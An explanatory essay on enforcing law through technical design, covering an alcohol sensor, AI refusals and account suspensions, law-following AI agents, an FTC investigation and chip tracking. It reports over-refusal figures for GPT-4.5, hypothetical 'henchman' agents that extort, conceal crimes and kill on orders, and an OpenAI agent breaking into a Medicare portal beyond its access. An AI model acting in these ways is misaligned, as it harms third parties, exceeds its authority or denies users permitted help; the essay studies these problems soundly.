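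In *Digisprudence*, Diver (2022), a legal scholar and former web developer, proposes tests that code should pass before anyone uses it, and writes that code that is not legitimate "should not be released". He argues that anyone with the power to shape citizens' behaviour in a democracy should use it legitimately. Constitutions limit what legislatures can do, so he sees no reason why a company should be free to impose whatever it likes through software.

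The tests concern the form of the code and not its purpose, so they apply equally to a good rule and a bad one. Diver matches each with a feature that makes code more troubling than written law:

- Code applies rigid rules, so its users should have some choice.
- Code is often opaque, so users should be able to learn where it came from, what it is for and how it works.
- Code takes effect immediately, so there should be some delay.
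- Code can be hard to change, so somebody should oversee it.

Diver puts contestability above all of these, which includes giving courts the evidence they need to examine what a program did. Acorroni contrasts this approach with that of Lessig, who wanted governments and citizens to step in when code threatened public values. Diver wants designers to deal with the problem before release. But companies may have little reason to apply such tests to themselves, so a legislature would probably have to require them.

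### What would have to change in an alcohol sensor?

Suppose the cheapest version of the sensor leaves a driver in a car that won't start, with no message on the dashboard. The driver can't tell whether she is over the limit, the sensor is faulty or the battery is flat. Applying Diver's tests would lead to something like this:

| Test | Change to the sensor |
|---|---|
| Choice | An emergency override, which the car records and an official reviews |
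| Origin | A message naming the law that requires the sensor and the company that made it |
| Purpose | A ban on using the readings for anything except preventing drunk driving |
| Operation | A display of the reading, the limit and the margin of error |
| Delay | A second test a few minutes later, before the car reports anything to the authorities |
| Oversight | A yearly inspection, and a public body that can order corrections |
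| Contestability | A record the driver can take to a court, and compensation for a wrongful block |

Most of these changes are cheap, but someone still has to decide at what reading the sensor should stop a driver. The American limit is generally 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, and Rich assumes that the sensor is accurate to within 0.0003. If it stopped every driver who measured 0.0797 or more, it would miss no drunk drivers as long as it worked properly, but it could also stop someone whose true level was 0.0794, which is legal. Rich favours a setting slightly below the limit, because the legal drivers it would stop are already somewhat impaired and would miss only a trip. This setting in effect lowers the legal limit a little, so the legislature, not the engineers, should choose it.

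Breakdowns are a more serious problem because they can strand people who haven't been drinking. If Americans started their cars 500 million times a day and the sensor wrongly blocked one start in a million, 500 people a day would be unable to drive to work or to a doctor.

American law entitles licensed drivers to a fair procedure before or after the state interferes with their licence. Requiring a hearing before an alcohol sensor could stop a car from starting would make the sensor useless, because the driver would be sober by the time the hearing ended. Rich thinks courts would probably accept a hearing afterwards, as they have when states suspended licences. At that hearing, the driver would need evidence of what the sensor measured.

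Keeping that evidence creates a privacy problem. A full record would show who regularly drinks at lunch, which would interest insurers, employers and advertisers. Rich also warns that manufacturers could add other equipment, such as a location tracker, and is sceptical of promises to make the data anonymous. Keeping no records would protect privacy best, but a driver whom the sensor had wrongly stopped could then prove nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to store the readings only in the car, delete them after a month and let the driver decide whether to release them sooner, except that an official has to see any use of the override.

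The override is the hardest change to accept, because it gives drunk drivers back the ability to break the law. A legislature might reasonably decide that too many of them would abuse it, and leave it out. It should do so openly when it passes the law, so that voters know whom to blame if a man can't drive his wife to hospital.

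## How are rules enforced on AI systems and their users?

An alcohol sensor enforces one rule based on one measurement, whereas a general-purpose AI model receives requests about almost anything and increasingly acts on them by sending emails, running programs and using websites. Lawmakers and AI companies therefore have to deal with both users who ask a model for something forbidden and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves and might break the law while doing so.

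### Refusals, suspensions and prosecutions

A chatbot will probably refuse to draft a threat to a witness because the company has trained the model to decline such requests. Many companies also run filters, which are separate programs that examine requests and answers and can block either. Training and filters are both ex-ante enforcement, and users can't tamper with them if the model runs on the company's own servers.

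Unlike a password check, a trained refusal is learned from examples, so nobody can list in advance every request the model will turn down. But the model can take account of context, and can usually distinguish a threat in a crime novel from a real one, which a list of banned words can't do. It can't check whether a user who says she is a nurse is telling the truth.

AI models sometimes answer forbidden requests and refuse permitted ones. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 refused 85 to 99 percent of forbidden requests, but also 15 to 29 percent of permitted ones. Such tests often use harmless requests that look suspicious, so wrongful refusals were probably much rarer in everyday use. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, but specialists still find gaps in the safeguards of current models.

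If a user gets past a refusal or keeps asking, the company can suspend the account. This is ex-post enforcement without a court, since the company examines its own records, decides what happened and imposes the penalty. Suspension also blocks further requests from that account, though the person may be able to open another, as some Australian children did after losing theirs. A user suspended by mistake may be able to appeal only to the company.

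Prosecution or a civil suit usually comes last. Fraud committed with the help of AI is still fraud, so prosecutors often need no special law. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a gang that tells an AI agent to find people who have recently made money from cryptocurrency and extort them. The agent finds a 16-year-old whose $1,000 investment has grown to more than $100,000. It threatens to send damaging fake pictures of him to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90 percent. American law already treats the threat as extortion and hiding the proceeds as money laundering, but the police would still have to find the gang.

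### Publishing a model's weights

If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. These users' requests don't go through the company's servers, so they bypass the filters there, and the company has no accounts to suspend or records to give the police.

A downloaded copy of a model includes its trained refusals, because they are part of the weights. But the person who runs the copy controls the machine and can alter the program, much as the owner of a computer could alter a film player. If somebody shares an altered copy, others can use it without knowing how to make the changes themselves, and the company can't recall copies already downloaded.

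The decision to publish a model is therefore the most important point of control. Before publication, the company can test what the model can do and keep it private if the results are alarming. Afterwards, enforcement depends on websites that distribute copies, firms that rent out computing power, and the police. Publication also has benefits, because researchers can examine the model and users can keep their data on their own computers. Those benefits may easily justify the loss of control if the model can do little harm, but publication cannot be undone, which is a strong reason for caution with a dangerous model.

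### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever the benefit to the user outweighs the risk. A henchman would obey many laws, but only while doing so benefited its user, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police stop.

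Punishing the people behind such an agent may deter too little, because the agent makes them less likely to be caught. Prosecutors cannot offer it a shorter sentence in exchange for testimony, as they might with a human accomplice, and its user may be able to erase its memory. The agent could also work across borders and carefully conceal evidence. It might even hide its crimes from the user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

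Suppose a fraud would bring in $100,000, and a conviction would be as bad for the fraudster as losing $1 million. If the chance of conviction with human accomplices is 15 percent, the expected penalty is $150,000, so the fraud isn't worth committing. If using an AI agent instead cut that chance to 5 percent, the expected penalty would fall to $50,000 and the fraud would be worth committing.

People also obey laws because they respect them, as Lessig said of his tax returns. An employee may refuse to falsify accounts even if nobody would find out. AI henchmen have no such reluctance, so a business that replaces its staff with them loses a safeguard that worked without the threat of a fine.

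The problem is worst in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. In another invented story, set in 2032, an American president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. They take control of the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The president might claim immunity under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, although lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. A soldier given the same order would have a duty to disobey it, but if the agents simply obey, the president needs no other person to agree to the plot.

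O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the law should require AI agents, at least in settings like this, to refuse illegal orders by design. They draw on Lessig's account of architecture but apply it to the actor instead of the place where people act. They also point out that the law already treats human agents and companies similarly. A human agent has no duty to follow a client's unlawful instructions. States charter companies only for lawful purposes, directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duties to it, and a court can dissolve a company that keeps offending.

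The proposal would give agents legal duties without giving them rights. Many crimes require intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether an AI system can have either. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that for many purposes we don't need to settle this question. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property complies with the law against doing so, whatever its mental state. A court could also ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

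In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) do not call for agents to obey every law perfectly. They care most about the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law of civil wrongs, and are unsure how much further the duty should go. In ordinary settings, fines and liability could discourage people from building or using "henchmen", agents that would break the law for their users. In government and other high-stakes work, anyone who wants to use an agent would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan consider this check essential before a government gives agents any of its power.

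AI companies have taken steps in this direction. OpenAI's published rules for its models require them to comply with applicable laws, and an early list of principles for Anthropic's model Claude included an instruction to prefer answers that had least to do with illegal activity. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a document that mostly gives reasons for the behaviour the company wants and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, as the company explained in *Claude's new constitution*. But a company that sells law-following agents may lose customers to one whose agents will break the law for their users, because every legal limit on an agent is, for a user, "a tax on the principal's goals". That is a good reason to make law-following a legal requirement instead of leaving it to the companies.

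### Ambiguous laws, unjust laws and who decides

The most obvious objection is that law is too vague for a machine to follow. The students who tried to program a speed limit and the bankruptcy statute had this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that programmers no longer need to translate the law into code, because AI models can read it as lawyers do, look up recent cases and consult a human lawyer on hard questions. They also accept that an agent, like a careful person, might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

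The evidence on models' legal reasoning was mixed. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 applied a rule to a set of facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, but models recalled the rule correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Models have become far more capable since then. The laws that most concern O'Keefe and colleagues are also the least affected by ambiguity. For example, an agent can recognise that extortion is a crime without a subtle theory of interpretation.

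The objection is harder to answer when laws are clear but were written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. A diner who books tables at two restaurants and cancels one is a minor nuisance, but a million agents that each book ten tables could leave a city's restaurants empty without breaking any law. According to the paper, legislatures may have to amend the law. It also suggests designing systems to accept law as a standard for their conduct. Such systems might respect the law's purpose, whereas a system that only avoids penalties has reason to look for loopholes.

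Laws can be unjust, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that laws passed by elected legislatures are a more legitimate guide for AI than values chosen by a company. They also want agents to follow constitutional law, so an agent could refuse an official's order that violated basic rights.

This reply is persuasive against the president in the story, but it gives no protection in a dictatorship, where the law may order the abuse. It is also incomplete in a democracy. An agent strictly following Virginia's criminal law in the 1960s would have refused to help Mildred and Richard Loving set up home together. The refusal would have left them free to do it themselves, but that freedom would be worth less in an economy where agents did most of the work people now do at computers.

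Someone also has to decide which laws are central, how sure an agent must be before it refuses, and who settles disagreements between the agent and its user. O'Keefe and colleagues leave these questions to later research. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the discussion without claiming a consensus.

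In practice, the company that trains an agent will be the first to interpret the law for it. Hildebrandt feared that code would concentrate power in this way. A further danger with government agents is that the officials they are supposed to restrain may also be the customers who specify how they should behave. A test before deployment would therefore be worth little unless somebody independent of those officials ran it.

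### The FTC asks for documents

Scholars are debating how to enforce rules through technical design, but enforcement in 2026 has still largely meant investigating after something goes wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the investigation to security incidents that had not previously been public.

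In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's article, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, along with privacy policies and marketing materials. It also planned to question executives, and later that month it demanded testimony from some at Anthropic, according to the Axios report *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

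The marketing materials probably matter because the FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that its safeguards were strong and its own records showed otherwise, the agency could argue that the company had deceived them. Relying on this power lets the FTC act without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. But it also means a company that promised little might be harder to pursue than one that promised a lot, even if its models were more dangerous.

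### Eighty-four days

Investigators can only examine incidents they know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives this timeline, drawn from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

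| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gained access. |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovered this while reviewing earlier training and testing. |
| 10 September | OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. |
| 11 September | Staff read the email. |
| 15 September | Services Australia told the country's cybersecurity agency. |
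| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details. |

The breach apparently went unnoticed for about eight weeks, and OpenAI then knew about it for almost four more before the government did. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had meant to send a full account after finishing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The government was also slow, taking 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

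In this case, the victim learned of the break-in from the company whose agent had done it, so the chance of any penalty depended on whether that company was willing to report itself. A fine for the breach, with no added penalty for hiding it, would discourage the company from reporting. Suppose the fine is A$10 million and a company that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. Staying silent then has an expected cost of A$1 million, while reporting costs A$10 million.

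A legislature could add a separate fine for concealment. In this example, reporting would be cheaper only if that fine exceeded A$90 million. If the law also halved the original fine for companies that reported promptly, a concealment fine above A$40 million would be enough. OpenAI reported the breach, so companies presumably also consider their reputation and the risk of a leak. But a duty to report within a few days, with a penalty for missing the deadline, would make enforcement depend less on these motives.

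The case also shows why O'Keefe and colleagues want to regulate the agent itself. Many computer crimes require intent, which a prosecutor may struggle to prove if nobody told the agent to break in. If the agent had checked whether it had permission to enter the system, and stopped when it didn't, there would have been no break-in to prosecute. Such an agent could still break in if it misunderstood its situation, for example by mistaking a real government website for part of a test.

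### Checking where a chip is

Governments can also regulate the hardware that AI runs on. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions by sending chips through other countries. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that large-scale smuggling undermines the controls. An export licence requirement does not physically prevent anyone from using a smuggled chip, which works wherever it is plugged in.

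The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips as possible methods.

A location signal can rely on the fact that data travels through optical fibre at no more than about 200,000 km a second. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have produced. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip can't be farther away than:

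200,000 km × t / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 0.01 seconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km, so it isn't in Beijing, about 4,500 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. A chip that never replies may be in China, or it may be in a lawful data centre with no internet connection.

Even so, inspectors could narrow their search to the silent chips. Suppose that 10,000 of a million exported chips have been smuggled and that all of those are silent, along with 2 percent of the others. About a third of the 29,800 silent chips would be smuggled, compared with one in a hundred chips chosen at random.

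This kind of check helps the authorities find and punish an offence, but it doesn't stop a smuggled chip from working. It is indirect regulation, like the American law that made telephone networks easier to tap. Designing chips to shut down outside approved countries would be ex-ante enforcement, but an error could then switch off a lawful customer's data centre.

The bill leaves the choice of method to the Department of Commerce. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and calls only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". Rehman's main criticism, which is sensible, is that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections when they should be unannounced, because a smuggler who knows when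 inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

Supporters of the bill say the tracking technology already exists, but the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, had told him privately that they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account.

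A feasible requirement can still do more harm than good. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that Congress should keep chip measures out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Foreign customers might, for instance, distrust a chip that reports its location and buy from a competitor. Chipmakers also have little commercial reason to want strict checks, since they earn the same from a chip whether or not it ends up with a smuggler.

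By 5 December 2026 the bill had not become law, but its prospects had improved. In mid-November senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve attaching three bills. The best known would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another of the three.

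If it passes, the people it is meant to catch will have more money to spend on evading it than the teenagers who kept their Snapchat accounts. Someone who smuggles thousands of chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, can afford to hire engineers to defeat a location check. If the engineers defeated it on one chip, they might be able to defeat it on every chip of the same design, though they could not copy the chips themselves as people copy a cracked film.
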